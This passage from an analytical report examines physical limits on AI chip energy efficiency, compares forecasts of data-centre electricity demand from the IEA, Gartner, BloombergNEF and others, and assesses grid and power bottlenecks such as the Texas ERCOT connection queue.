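| 55% | 2030 | 2034 | 2038 |
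| 40% | 2033 | 2038 | 2043 |
| 29% (doubling every 2.7 years) | 2036 | 2043 | 2049 |
| 10% | 2061 | 2078 | 2094 |

The 29% row uses the doubling time that Ho and colleagues quote for ordinary processors since 2000 and for GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic. The growth rate affects the date more than the amount of room does. At 40% growth, the 25-fold difference between the smallest and largest room in the table moves the date by only ten years, while at 200-fold room, the dates for the fastest and slowest growth are 44 years apart. If voltage stays at 0.5 volts, the room halves, and at 40% growth chips would reach the floor only about two years sooner.

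The rate of improvement has to be measured for the same kind of operation as the floor. Applying a rate that mixes number formats, as Huang's law does, to a gap measured at 16 bits would make the floor look closer than it is. At 16 bits, Blackwell's gain over the H100 was less than the doubling that 40% a year would have produced in two years, but one generation is not enough to establish a slowdown.

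### Two earlier forecasts

A late-2020 LessWrong post, *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, uses the Landauer limit alone to estimate when AI progress would slow. It puts the energy of a transistor switch in TSMC's 5-nanometre process at 1,175 times the limit, which leaves room for a reduction of about three orders of magnitude. At the existing pace of miniaturisation, chips would reach the limit in about twenty years, or in ten if wires and other losses took up some of that room. After that, a calculation that used $1,000 of electricity in 2020 would still need at least about $1 of electricity, and AI would have to improve through better algorithms.

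A 1,175-fold gain in twenty years is 42% a year, almost exactly the rate behind the 2038 date, so the two forecasts disagree about how much improvement is left. The post compares a real switch with one that has no protection against thermal noise. The middle of the range that Ho and colleagues use for a reliable switch is about 60 times the Landauer limit, which left room for only about a 20-fold gain per switch in 2020. But the post's twenty-year forecast also leaves out gains from using fewer switches per operation, which it mentions as a caveat. These two omissions partly cancel, which is why its date, 2040, is only two years later.

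The post's argument that a physical limit would lead to an AI winter is weaker. By its own figures, training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have cost $5 million at market prices, including $350,000 for electricity. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 costs $30,000 to buy and uses $3,000 of electricity over five years. Commenters on the post also pointed out that algorithms were already improving quickly, citing an OpenAI study that found a 44-fold gain in training efficiency over seven years on one image-recognition task.

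Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) bases its forecast on transistor size instead of transistor energy. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all progress in speed. They assumed that transistors could not shrink below 0.7 nanometres and that each core would need a minimum number of transistors. In the median simulation, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. GPU speed then levels off at between 10^14 and 10^15 32-bit operations a second, with the plateau starting between 2027 and 2035.

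This is a limit on the speed of one chip, and it would limit energy efficiency only if power stayed the same. The model has no separate term for heat. In a comment under the LessWrong version of *Predicting GPU Performance*, one of its two writers explained that estimates from the Landauer limit give much the same answer as limits on size. Besiroglu's later work on energy suggests somewhat more time, with a central date of 2038 if efficiency improves 40% a year.

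The size model probably stops progress too early. It uses the names of manufacturing processes as a stand-in for transistor size, but a "3-nanometre" process has gates 48 nanometres apart, so its real dimensions can shrink much further than the names suggest. A roadmap from the Belgian research centre imec, reported by Wccftech, runs to 2046, though its dates do not mark the start of production. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also left out stacked chips and tensor cores. Nvidia's A100 reached 156 trillion 32-bit operations a second with tensor cores in 2020, which already falls within their final range.

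### What industry roadmaps leave

The chip industry's own projections are more pessimistic about individual switches. The main public one is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), a consensus forecast by engineers that looks about fifteen years ahead. IRDS's *More Moore* (2016) projected that each new manufacturing generation would cut the energy per switch by about 36%. *More Moore* (2020) projected cuts of only 11% per generation up to 2034, because voltage and capacitance were no longer falling as they used to. Over six generations, cuts of 36% would reduce the energy per switch about 15-fold, while cuts of 11% would reduce it only about twofold.

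In *Industry perspective* (2025), Frank and Edwards conclude from such roadmaps that logic-gate efficiency will improve only about twofold over the next dozen years. In their 2023 talk, they allowed for perhaps another fourfold improvement after that, or eightfold in all, before thermal noise becomes a problem. In *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing* (2022), Frank calculates that by 2037 the energy per transistor channel, the path current takes through the switch, will fall to about 80 kT. That is close to the 61 kT that an H100-sized chip would need to avoid thermal errors. A complete logic signal takes far more energy, around 0.2 femtojoules, because it also has to charge wires and the gates that follow.

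The gap between the eightfold and 200-fold estimates is too large to come only from the difference in what they measure. If a tenth of an H100's transistors switch in each cycle, a 16-bit operation takes about 14,800 switches at 48 attojoules (thousandths of a femtojoule) each, including the energy of wires and memory. The central floor corresponds to 4,800 switches at 0.7 attojoules each, so the 207-fold room for improvement combines a threefold gain from fewer switches with a nearly seventyfold gain from less energy per switch. If energy per switch could fall only eightfold, the total room would be about 25-fold, and chips whose efficiency improves 40% a year would use it up around 2032.

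The two estimates agree on the near future. With the roadmap's values for 2037 (a gate spacing of 38 nanometres and 0.6 volts), the wire term falls by a factor of about 1.7, close to the roadmap's twofold reduction. The rest of the seventyfold reduction depends on much smaller transistors, better insulation and lower voltages, none of which the roadmap projects by then. The central figure of 200-fold is therefore best read as what physics permits, and 25-fold as what engineers can currently see how to build. Better designs could raise the smaller figure, because the model's range includes chips with as few as a tenth of the central number of switches.

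The roadmap reading may be too gloomy. Frank works at Vaire Computing, which develops reversible chips and benefits if conventional ones are near their end. Frank had already suggested in *Reversible Computing* (2004) that the practical limit might be only ten times beyond the chips of that time. Hiramoto and Wakabayashi (2024), in *Future Perspectives of CMOS Logic Innovation Beyond 2nm*, expect progress to slow but not to stop soon, and worry more about heat per unit of area. Semiconductor Digest reports that TSMC's 2-nanometre process uses 24–35% less power than its 3-nanometre process. That saving is two to three times the average step in the 2020 roadmap.

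A US Department of Energy programme has a far more ambitious target of a thousandfold gain in the energy efficiency of microelectronics over two decades, or a doubling every two years (Kaarsberg, 2024). AI chips improving at that rate would pass the central floor within about sixteen years, so the target is a poor guide to how fast CMOS will improve.

Measuring the gains from devices and system design separately gives a better guide to the rate of improvement. Frank and Edwards compare ASCI Red and Frontier, the supercomputers that led the world ranking in 1997 and 2022. Efficiency rose about 41,600-fold between them, or 53% a year. Better devices contributed a factor of about 200 and better system design a factor of about 208, each close to 24% a year. The ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic throughout, so shorter number formats did not inflate these gains.

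If devices now improve at the roadmap's pace of about 5% a year and design keeps up its 24%, efficiency improves about 30% a year. That is the low end of the central estimate for the next few years, and at that rate chips would reach the 200-fold floor in the early 2040s. If design gains also stop, efficiency grows about 5% a year, and chips would take more than a century to reach the floor. Its date would then hardly matter, because power would be growing almost as fast as computing long before chips got there.

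## Models of electricity demand and why they disagree

The dating formula needs growth rates for both computing and efficiency, and much of the evidence on computing growth comes from forecasts of data centres' electricity use. Some forecasters count the servers that factories will ship, some extend past growth in AI computing, and others add up the data centres that companies plan to build. Their results differ widely. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* that published forecasts of American data centres' electricity use in 2030 span several hundred terawatt-hours, which is a lot compared with the 649 TWh that Smith and colleagues expect.

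### Counting servers

The IEA starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship, because servers are the main users of electricity in a data centre. In outline, the calculation is:

electricity use = servers in operation × rated power × average load × PUE × hours in the year

The IEA takes its shipment figures up to 2030 from Omdia, a market-research firm. In its central projection, the Base Case, yearly shipments of accelerators grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. By 2030, manufacturers ship about 20 GW of AI servers a year, not counting cooling or ordinary servers. Over the same period, electricity use at AI-focused data centres more than triples to 465 TWh, and the total for all data centres rises from 485 TWh to about 950 TWh.

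Estimates of electricity demand depend heavily on the average load assumed, as a rough reconstruction shows. If AI server shipments rise evenly from 9 GW in 2025, which is the 2030 figure divided by 2.2, and servers shipped during 2030 run for half of that year, then servers shipped after 2025 would provide about 68 GW of running capacity in 2030. At full rated power and a PUE of 1.2, they would use about 715 TWh that year. The IEA's 465 TWh therefore implies an average load below two-thirds of rated power, and lower still once older servers are included. An average load of 80%, which Smith and colleagues assume for training, would put demand more than 100 TWh above the IEA's figure.

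The IEA also has three alternative cases. In the Lift-Off Case, people adopt AI faster, and industry and governments gradually resolve shortages of chips and grid connections. In the 2025 version, electricity use triples by 2030, to roughly 1,250 TWh. In the Headwinds Case, adoption is slower, AI revenue is too low to sustain investment, and local opposition and power problems delay construction. The High Efficiency Case keeps the Base Case's demand for AI and other digital services but assumes smaller models, better software and perhaps more computing on users' devices.

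In April 2026 the IEA moved the Lift-Off Case closer to the Base Case until 2030, because shortages make very fast growth less likely. It also delayed the point at which the Headwinds and High Efficiency cases fall below the Base Case, because investment is strong. The cases spread out after 2030. According to ETV Bharat's *Global Data Centre Energy Demand Jump 26% In 2026* (2026), a United Nations report gives a range of 700 to 1,700 TWh for 2035. The report's 2030 figure, 945 TWh, matches the IEA's original projection, so the UN's 2035 range probably comes from the IEA's cases too.

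This method has the advantage of limiting projected demand to servers that factories can build. Its weak point is the shipment forecast. The IEA's 2.2-fold rise over five years is only 17% a year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of AI computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With efficiency improving 1.4-fold a year, that implies power growth of about 1.8-fold a year, which would produce the IEA's five-year increase in about sixteen months. The comparison somewhat understates the power growth implied by the IEA's forecast, because the IEA counts chips and newer chips draw more power each. But most of the gap remains, and it reflects disagreement about how long shortages of memory and other parts will limit production.

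### Extending the growth of AI computing

Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, started from the computing that AI developers want to do. Their white paper, *Scaling Intelligence*, projects the power needed for the largest training runs:

power of a training run = total compute ÷ (energy efficiency × length of the run)

The researchers expect the compute used to train leading models to keep growing four- to fivefold a year and the efficiency of leading chips to keep improving by about 40% a year. Training runs have been getting longer by 26–50% a year, which lowers the power needed by spreading the same work over more time. The researchers assume that growth in run length will slow to 10–20% a year, because many runs now last over 100 days and developers want results sooner.

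With middle values, power grows 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8-fold, a year. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast 2.2- to 2.9-fold growth a year, and the low end is the historical rate. Five years at those rates would multiply power by roughly 50 to 200. The largest training runs used about 100 MW when they wrote, so the largest would then use 5 to 20 GW. Their forecast for 2030 is 4 to 16 GW.

The length of training runs is the least certain part of the forecast. If developers cannot make runs longer, they may buy more chips and use more power, as the upper end of the forecast assumes, or they could settle for less compute. The projection does not model in detail whether anyone can supply the power, and the researchers warn that the upper end may not be feasible. Spreading a run over several sites would ease the problem, and Google DeepMind has already trained models this way.

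For AI as a whole, Epoch AI and EPRI looked at growth in chip production, companies' capital spending and other groups' forecasts. They concluded that more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide and more than 50 GW in the United States is plausible by 2030. For the American figure, they started from an estimated 5 GW and assumed that the country keeps half of the world's AI capacity.

That starting point looks low. Epoch AI's later estimate of 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025 would put the US half at 15 GW. Growing from 30 GW to 100 GW by the end of 2030 would require an increase of only 27% a year. If AI's power use kept doubling every year, it would pass 100 GW before the end of 2027. Even if the 30 GW estimate is somewhat too high, 100 GW looks more like a cautious minimum than a central forecast.

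### Adding up planned data centres

Utilities have to plan for particular places, so they usually start from lists of projects. *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez et al., 2025) describes how the consultancy E3 does this for the United States. E3 lists facilities with their power draw, floor area, owner and location, and checks the list against utilities' data in the main markets. It then classes each facility as existing, under construction or planned. For later years it infers growth from population and economic trends. Little data exist on how many grid connection requests lead to finished data centres, so E3 counts mainly publicly announced projects, which gives a cautious estimate, and builds alternative scenarios from there.

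The requests are unreliable because developers often apply to several utilities for one data centre and build wherever they get power first. Each utility sees a separate project, so adding up their forecasts counts the same data centre more than once. Xie and colleagues compare this with what wind, solar and storage developers have long done. Fewer than a quarter of the generating projects in connection queues have gone into operation.

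Utilities correct for this in different ways. Georgia Power assigns each project probabilities for its location, choice of supplier, timing and size, simulates thousands of outcomes and adds the median to its ordinary forecast. AEP Ohio counts only projects with signed agreements. Both utilities' project lists have shrunk quickly. Georgia Power's expected additions fell by 6 GW between two quarters of 2025. AEP Ohio's requests fell from 30 GW to 13 GW after the state's regulator approved a tariff that makes data centres pay for 85% of the energy they request over 12 years, whether or not they use it.

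Even the projects that go ahead draw less than their nameplate power, the maximum that their equipment could use. Data centres served by PG&E in California peak at about 67% of nameplate on average. In one large utility's area, E3 found that fewer than half of the data centres averaged more than 80% of their own peak, although planners often assume that a data centre's average load will exceed 90% of the power it requested.

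These corrections compound. AEP Ohio's original 30 GW at a 90% load gives a forecast of 237 TWh a year. Starting from 13 GW, with peaks at 67% of nameplate and an average load of 80% of peak, gives 61 TWh, about a quarter as much. A raw list of requests is therefore a poor guide to future electricity use, although the PG&E ratio may not hold in Ohio and the new tariff may have driven away some real projects along with the duplicates.

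### How forecasts changed in 2026

Forecasts from all three methods keep changing, and most recent revisions have been upward. The IEA first projected in April 2025 that data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), and its projection was still about 950 TWh in April 2026. The *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, puts the figure at 1,000 TWh, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The new figure comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario and looks rounded, so the increase may be smaller than it seems.

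In November 2025, the research and advisory company Gartner forecast 980 TWh for 2030 (Gartner, 2025). Seven months later, it raised that forecast to more than 1,200 TWh (Gartner, 2026). Its estimate for 2025 barely changed, so nearly all of the revision came from faster expected growth. Gartner now expects AI servers to use 258 TWh in 2027, which is 60% of what it had earlier forecast for them in 2030.

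The energy research firm BloombergNEF raised its forecast far more. In July 2026 it forecast that American data centres would need 194 GW in 2035, 83% more than it had forecast in December (TechSpot, *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035*, 2026). It raised the forecast because it now expects companies to build more AI projects over the decade (Hindustan Times, *AI boom could make data centers consume 20% of US electricity*).

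| Forecast | Original | 2026 revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA: world, 2030 | 945 TWh (April 2025) | 1,000 TWh (November) | +6% |
| Gartner: world, 2030 | 980 TWh (November 2025) | over 1,200 TWh (June) | at least +22% |
| BloombergNEF: United States, 2035 | about 106 GW (December 2025) | 194 GW (July) | +83% |

*BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (Walton, 2026) describes another BloombergNEF model, which is based on chips. It forecasts US demand of 118 GW in 2030 and 207 GW in 2033, which is already more than the firm's other forecast gives for 2035. *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (BloombergNEF, 2026) forecasts global demand of 2,354 TWh in 2035, far above the top of the UN's range.

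Other forecasters have also raised their estimates. Xie and colleagues show that the consultancy McKinsey raised its American forecast twice during 2024. EPRI has more than doubled its 2024 forecast, and S&P, a financial data company, raised its figure by over a third between October and April, according to Dir.bg's *Центровете за данни ще използват една пета от електроенергията на САЩ*. These revisions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because forecasters follow the same project announcements and chip orders. They also reflect changed opinions about future demand, not measured electricity use.

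The IEA changed its forecast much less than the others did, partly because it accounts for shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, which it says moderate its outlook. Gartner expects grid supply to be insufficient for future data centres, so its 1,200 TWh is closer to what operators would like to use. Estimating when power supply will become the limit requires a forecast like Gartner's, because one that already includes the shortages will always seem to fit within the available supply.

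### Rated power, average power and missing data

Part of the spread between forecasts comes from their units. Gartner forecasts both 1,200 TWh and 290 GW for 2030. The gigawatt figure is peak capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026). Running 290 GW all year would take 2,540 TWh, so Gartner's two figures imply an average load of about 47% of capacity. The *World Energy Outlook* implies nearly the same load. It counts 120 GW of data-centre capacity today and expects another 120 GW by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Using 1,000 TWh a year would mean running the combined 240 GW at 48%.

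BloombergNEF's 194 GW must also be a measure of capacity or peak demand. If American data centres drew that much all year, they would use 1,700 TWh. BloombergNEF expects them to use a fifth of the country's electricity in 2035, so total use would have to be about 8,500 TWh, more than twice what utilities sold in 2023. Its 118 GW for 2030 falls between the 74 GW average and the 148 GW of grid connections that Smith and colleagues forecast for the same year. We cannot tell which forecast is higher without knowing which quantity BloombergNEF means.

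Average load matters most and is the hardest to check, because few operators publish it. Raising it from 47% to 60% would increase Gartner's estimate of 2030 electricity use by more than 300 TWh with no additional servers. Even past consumption is uncertain. For 2025, the IEA estimates 485 TWh and Gartner 447 TWh, a difference of 8%. When the IEA added up the 2024 electricity use of four large technology companies, it had to infer Amazon's use from figures on water.

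Assumptions about cooling add to the uncertainty. In Gartner's figures, cooling and other infrastructure use 159 TWh in 2025, or 55% as much as the servers, and the ratio is still 53% in 2027, after AI servers have nearly tripled their use. Smith and colleagues estimate overhead of 14.5% for American facilities with AI equipment. If that lower figure applied to the servers added between 2025 and 2027, Gartner's 2027 total of 702 TWh would fall by about 60 TWh. The two figures may not be comparable, since Gartner's "other infrastructure" could include storage and network equipment.

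### Energy per task

Demand also depends on what people ask AI to do, which is changing quickly. The IEA estimates that GPUs use 0.31 watt-hours for a text answer from a large model and 50 watt-hours for an agentic task with reasoning. In an agentic task, the AI plans and carries out several steps, often using other software. With reasoning, it writes out a long chain of intermediate work before answering.

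The IEA derived the 50 watt-hour figure by scaling up energy tests of a medium-sized open model to four to six successive calls, not by measuring a product. The same model uses only 0.05 watt-hours for a plain text answer, so the change of task alone raises energy use a thousandfold. Commercial systems run more efficiently than these tests, the figures cover only GPUs, and agents' energy use varies enormously, so the estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

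AI companies' own figures are close to the IEA's number for text. Google reported a median of 0.24 watt-hours per text prompt in 2025, and OpenAI an average of 0.34. Ordinary chat therefore cannot explain the electricity that AI uses, as the IEA shows with a simple calculation. Suppose people make 10 billion queries a day, about the number of internet searches worldwide, and each uses a generous 1 watt-hour:

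10 billion × 1 Wh × 365 days ≈ 3.6 TWh a year

That 3.6 TWh is less than 1% of the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025, and about 2% of the roughly 150 TWh used at AI-focused sites. It averages 0.4 GW over the year, while individual AI companies are trying to secure tens of gigawatts.

The rest must go to other work, such as training, video, agents and business uses that do not appear in public user numbers. Epoch AI and EPRI estimate that training, experiments and inference each take about a third of AI's power, but the IEA believes that inference already dominates. No company that has published its energy per query has said how it will use its planned capacity.

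Google's median also doesn't reflect heavy users. If 10% of the 10 billion daily tasks were agentic and used 50 watt-hours each, the median would hardly move, but those tasks would use 18 TWh a year. If all the tasks were agentic, they would use about 180 TWh a year, more than AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Forecasts of AI's electricity use therefore depend heavily on how many tasks people give to agents, and there is no long record to extrapolate from. Agents can also run without anyone waiting for an answer, so human attention no longer limits their use.

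### Rebound and the Jevons paradox

Better efficiency could lower or raise these forecasts. It reduces the electricity needed for each computation, but it also makes computing cheaper, so people may use more of it. This response is called rebound. If chips became twice as efficient and people did 30% more computing, electricity use would fall by 35% instead of 50%. If the extra use outweighs the saving, total electricity use rises, which is known as the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's use of coal.

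The strength of the effect depends on electricity's share of the total cost. By Ho and colleagues' figures, an H100's electricity over five years costs only a tenth as much as the chip. Doubling its efficiency, with price and speed unchanged, would cut the total cost by less than 5%. People would have to double their computing in response to that small saving to keep electricity use the same, which is implausible. Better software reduces cost much more, because a model that needs half as many operations needs half as many chips as well as half the electricity. A doubling of use is then much more plausible.

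Where power supply limits computing, rebound cancels the whole electricity saving from an efficiency gain, without any change in price. An owner with idle GPUs and a full grid connection would use the gain to run more computing, and the site's electricity use would stay the same. This falls short of the Jevons paradox, in which electricity use rises.

The IEA believes that the Jevons paradox applies to AI, with efficiency gains "fuelling broader adoption". Its figures are consistent with this but do not prove it. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, while energy per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If both figures describe the same kind of work, AI did about fifteen times as much work. The big AI providers reported only three times as many users, so the remaining fivefold increase would have to come from heavier use, harder tasks or training.

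Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, reject the Jevons explanation. They argue that demand is outpacing efficiency because a new technology is spreading quickly, and that this would be happening anyway. The available data are not enough to tell whether they are right, because AI became cheaper and more capable at the same time. But they also note that AI researchers have often put efficiency gains into training even bigger models, which increased electricity use and is a form of rebound whatever caused the wider boom. Some rebound is therefore very likely, but it remains unproven that efficiency has raised AI's total electricity use.

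Forecasts often leave out rebound. The IEA's High Efficiency Case, for example, keeps demand for AI services the same as in the Base Case even though computing would be cheaper. Rebound can greatly change when power reaches the ceiling. In the earlier illustration, where efficiency grows 1.4-fold a year, that happens after three years. If efficiency grew 1.8-fold a year instead, it would happen after 4.7 years with no rebound, 3.7 years if half of the extra gain (on a logarithmic scale) went into more computing, and three years with complete rebound.

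### Checking the forecasts

Regulators must approve power stations and grid connections based on these forecasts. Koomey (2026), in *New report out today*, summarises a guide for them that he published in March 2026 with GridLab, a non-profit that advises on electricity grids. The guide advises regulators to examine the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth in their region. Two of those assumptions, how much computing people will want and how efficiently data centres will provide it, are uncertain, and duplicate connection requests may inflate the total. The guide also warns against a long-standing habit of overestimating the energy use of information technology and against repeating unchecked "amazing factoids".

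This is sound advice for a single utility, as the experience of AEP Ohio and Georgia Power shows. It is less clear that forecasts for the whole world are too high. Global use is one of the few quantities that anyone has been able to check against a recent forecast. The IEA found that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, in line with its projection. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives a slower growth rate of 12% a year for the previous five years.

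The check is weak because the IEA made both the forecast and the estimate of what happened, and the large technology companies had not yet reported their 2025 electricity use. One year is also weak evidence about 2030. From 2025, growth at the old rate of 12% a year would lead to about 855 TWh in 2030, and growth at the new rate of 17% to about 1,060 TWh. The Base Case lies between the two.

The results for 2026 will be more informative. To reach 950 TWh in 2030 at a steady pace, the IEA's total would have to grow about 14% a year, reaching 555 TWh in 2026. Gartner expects 565 TWh in 2026, which is growth of 26% because its estimate for 2025 is lower. Since the two forecasts for 2026 are almost the same, only the growth rate can show which is closer.

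## The data-centre build-out as evidence: what binds now

Large data centres are visible in satellite images while under construction, and local authorities publish many of the permits. Counting these sites does not require forecasting demand, so it is the most direct check on whether the power-supply limit already binds. The counts show that a lack of power delays particular companies and regions but has not stopped AI's total capacity from growing very quickly.

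### Sites under construction

For the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the IEA tracked 93 large sites built for AI. Tom's Hardware reports that their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, and the IEA expects it to reach about 50 GW when they are finished. At the pace of those two years, about 7.5 GW a year, adding the remaining 33 GW would take until early 2031. Growth at these sites overstates the growth of AI capacity as a whole, because the count leaves out many AI chips in older or smaller buildings.

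Epoch AI tracks the largest single site by IT power, the power for computing equipment excluding cooling. The record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It rose from 237 MW at a Google site in August 2024 to 946 MW at SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in June 2026. By November, an Amazon site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

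Current plans imply that the power capacity of the largest site will grow more slowly over the next two years. The largest site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in May 2028. That is 2.4 times the record set 23 months earlier, in June 2026, which implies a doubling time of about 18 months. At the earlier ten-month doubling time, the record would be around 4,600 MW by then. Epoch AI lists only planned sites where construction has started, so a bigger one could still appear, but its builders would have to work very fast. The slowdown may also have nothing to do with power, since a company can choose to build several large sites instead of one giant one.

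Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its visible cooling equipment or, when the chips are known, from the number of chips and the power of their servers. About 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With a ten-month doubling time, an error of that size shifts a date by about five months. Incomplete coverage is a larger problem, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes only about 44% of the world's AI computing, at 86 sites. Both counts also over-represent successful projects, because satellite images don't show projects that never get a power connection.

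Even so, some sites have grown so fast that power cannot be a hard barrier for the richest companies. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, grew from 211 MW in January 2026 to about 824 MW in November.

### Waiting for power

Grid connections are slow because every new plant or large customer changes the flows on nearby lines, and engineers have to study the effect first. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) puts the median wait for a new American power plant at 55 months, up from under 20. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie thinks new transmission lines are five to ten years away, according to ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Fortune that utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure" after 25 years of flat demand. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh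 expects 50–60% of data-centre projects to miss developers' one-to-two-year schedules, Arshad reports.

Transformers, gas turbines and other power equipment are also scarce. The IEA expects the shortage to last for years, and Tom's Hardware singles out turbine blades. The wait for turbines matters because many developers want to avoid the grid by burning gas on site. By August 2026 the IEA had found plans for about 180 GW of new gas plants linked to American data centres, nearly as much as the European Union's entire installed gas capacity (TRT Haber, *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*). The IEA found 11 GW in Canada and only 4 GW in the rest of the world. Most of this capacity is still only planned, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that satellite images show many on-site gas projects at an early stage.

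### The Texas queue

The most quoted evidence of a shortage comes from Texas. Companies apply to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to connect large loads such as data centres. Requests rose from 63 GW to 233 GW in fourteen months, according to BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests*. They reached 438 GW in June 2026 and about 474 GW in August. As of June, the most the grid had ever supplied at once was 85.5 GW, and the record has since passed 90 GW.

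The queue is a poor forecast because joining it cost almost nothing. A company only had to fill in an information form, as Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026) explains, so duplicate requests were easy to make. A breakdown by ERCOT (2026) shows how few projects had gone further by April:

| Stage in April 2026 | GW |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 |
| Under ERCOT's review | 93.7 |
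| Connection requirements met | 22 |
| Approved to start, not yet running | 3.2 |
| Running | 5.9 |

ERCOT's process for studying connection requests made the queue longer. It studied projects one at a time, and by the time it finished a study, new requests nearby had made the result outdated. Jeff Billo, an ERCOT vice president, called this a "study doom loop" in KEDT's *ERCOT to update planning process for connecting data centers, other large loads* (2026). Slow studies give developers a reason to apply early and often. ERCOT's preliminary forecast, which counts over 250 GW of large loads, puts peak demand at 368 GW in 2032, but ERCOT says that figure is wrong.

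Standard discounts don't fully correct the overstatement in proposed capacity. The Uptime Institute expects half of all proposals above 100 MW to go ahead and half of those to reach their planned power, so about a quarter of the total would come into use (*Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels*, 2026). This estimate is on the low side because it leaves out sites that reach only part of their planned power. Applied to Texas, it still gives almost 120 GW, more than the whole state has ever used at once.

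ERCOT now assesses large projects together, starting with a round called Batch Zero. Each project in the study can get all or part of its requested capacity, or a place in a later round. In September, ERCOT put 66.4 GW in the top tier, set 127.9 GW aside for study and excluded 302.2 GW, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The utility AEP Texas has 41 GW under contract through 2030 (Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*), though it warns that the timing depends on available resources.

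In Texas, a political decision is currently holding up large new data centres, and building more power stations would not get them connected while the pause lasts. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data-centre projects, and ERCOT paused Batch Zero and stopped letting data centres of 75 MW or more switch on. Some classification work resumed, but by 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on connections. The audit is due on 10 December, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centres, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

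### Electricity, wires, money or memory

Commentators disagree about what holds AI back, partly because "power" can mean electricity, the lines that carry it or permission to connect to the grid. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* makes the bluntest case for an electricity shortage, but its headline misstates figures from the insurance broker Howden. Those figures, 19% for demand and 2% for supply, are growth rates, and they do not mean that demand is ten times supply.

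Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, makes a better case, about the 2030s. If American AI data centres grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030 and then grow tenfold again, they will need 500 GW in 2035. Running all year, they would use about 4,400 TWh, more electricity than all American customers buy today. Rising prices or disappointing revenue could end this trend first. But Horton's advice to invest in energy infrastructure now is justified even if there is only a fair chance that the trend holds, because power lines and plants take so long to build.

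Others, such as Gillett, argue that the United States has enough generation and that the bottleneck is getting electricity to the right place. Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School told Live Science that the scarce resource is "reliable, firm capacity at the right place and the right time" (*What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?*). The long waits for grid connections fit this view well.

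Wholesale electricity prices are the best evidence that generation is getting scarce, as well as the wires that deliver it. In mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states they rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent market monitor blamed data centres for up to a quarter of the increase, as Ostrovsky reports. Some observers instead blame the regional grid operator's flawed forecasts, and they point to Texas, where prices depend less on forecasts and rose much less. The wires still appear to be the tighter limit, but the price rise makes it risky to assume that generation will stay plentiful.

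Epoch AI took a third position in a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, whose subtitle calls power "less of a bottleneck than you think". It argues that buyers who can afford the chips can afford expensive power. A $30,000 H100 uses only $3,000 of electricity over five years, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost by only 9%, while leaving the chip idle for one year would waste a fifth of its working life, worth $6,000. On-site gas turbines, or solar panels with batteries, can also be ready sooner than a new power line. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre into operation in 122 days.

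Epoch AI's argument is strong for a few rich companies over the next year or two but weaker for the whole industry, because willingness to pay mostly decides who gets the next turbine and does not quickly produce more of them. Howden calculates that data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power, about 110 GW, from off-grid sources to keep their share of grid capacity constant through 2030, and considers that unlikely. Money also does less to overcome local opposition. On 3 November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

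The IEA considers memory chips and chip packaging scarce too, and more electricity would not produce more of either. The best evidence on the other side is that Microsoft and Amazon had GPUs sitting idle because they lacked places to plug them in. Chips can be scarce worldwide while some companies are shorter of power.

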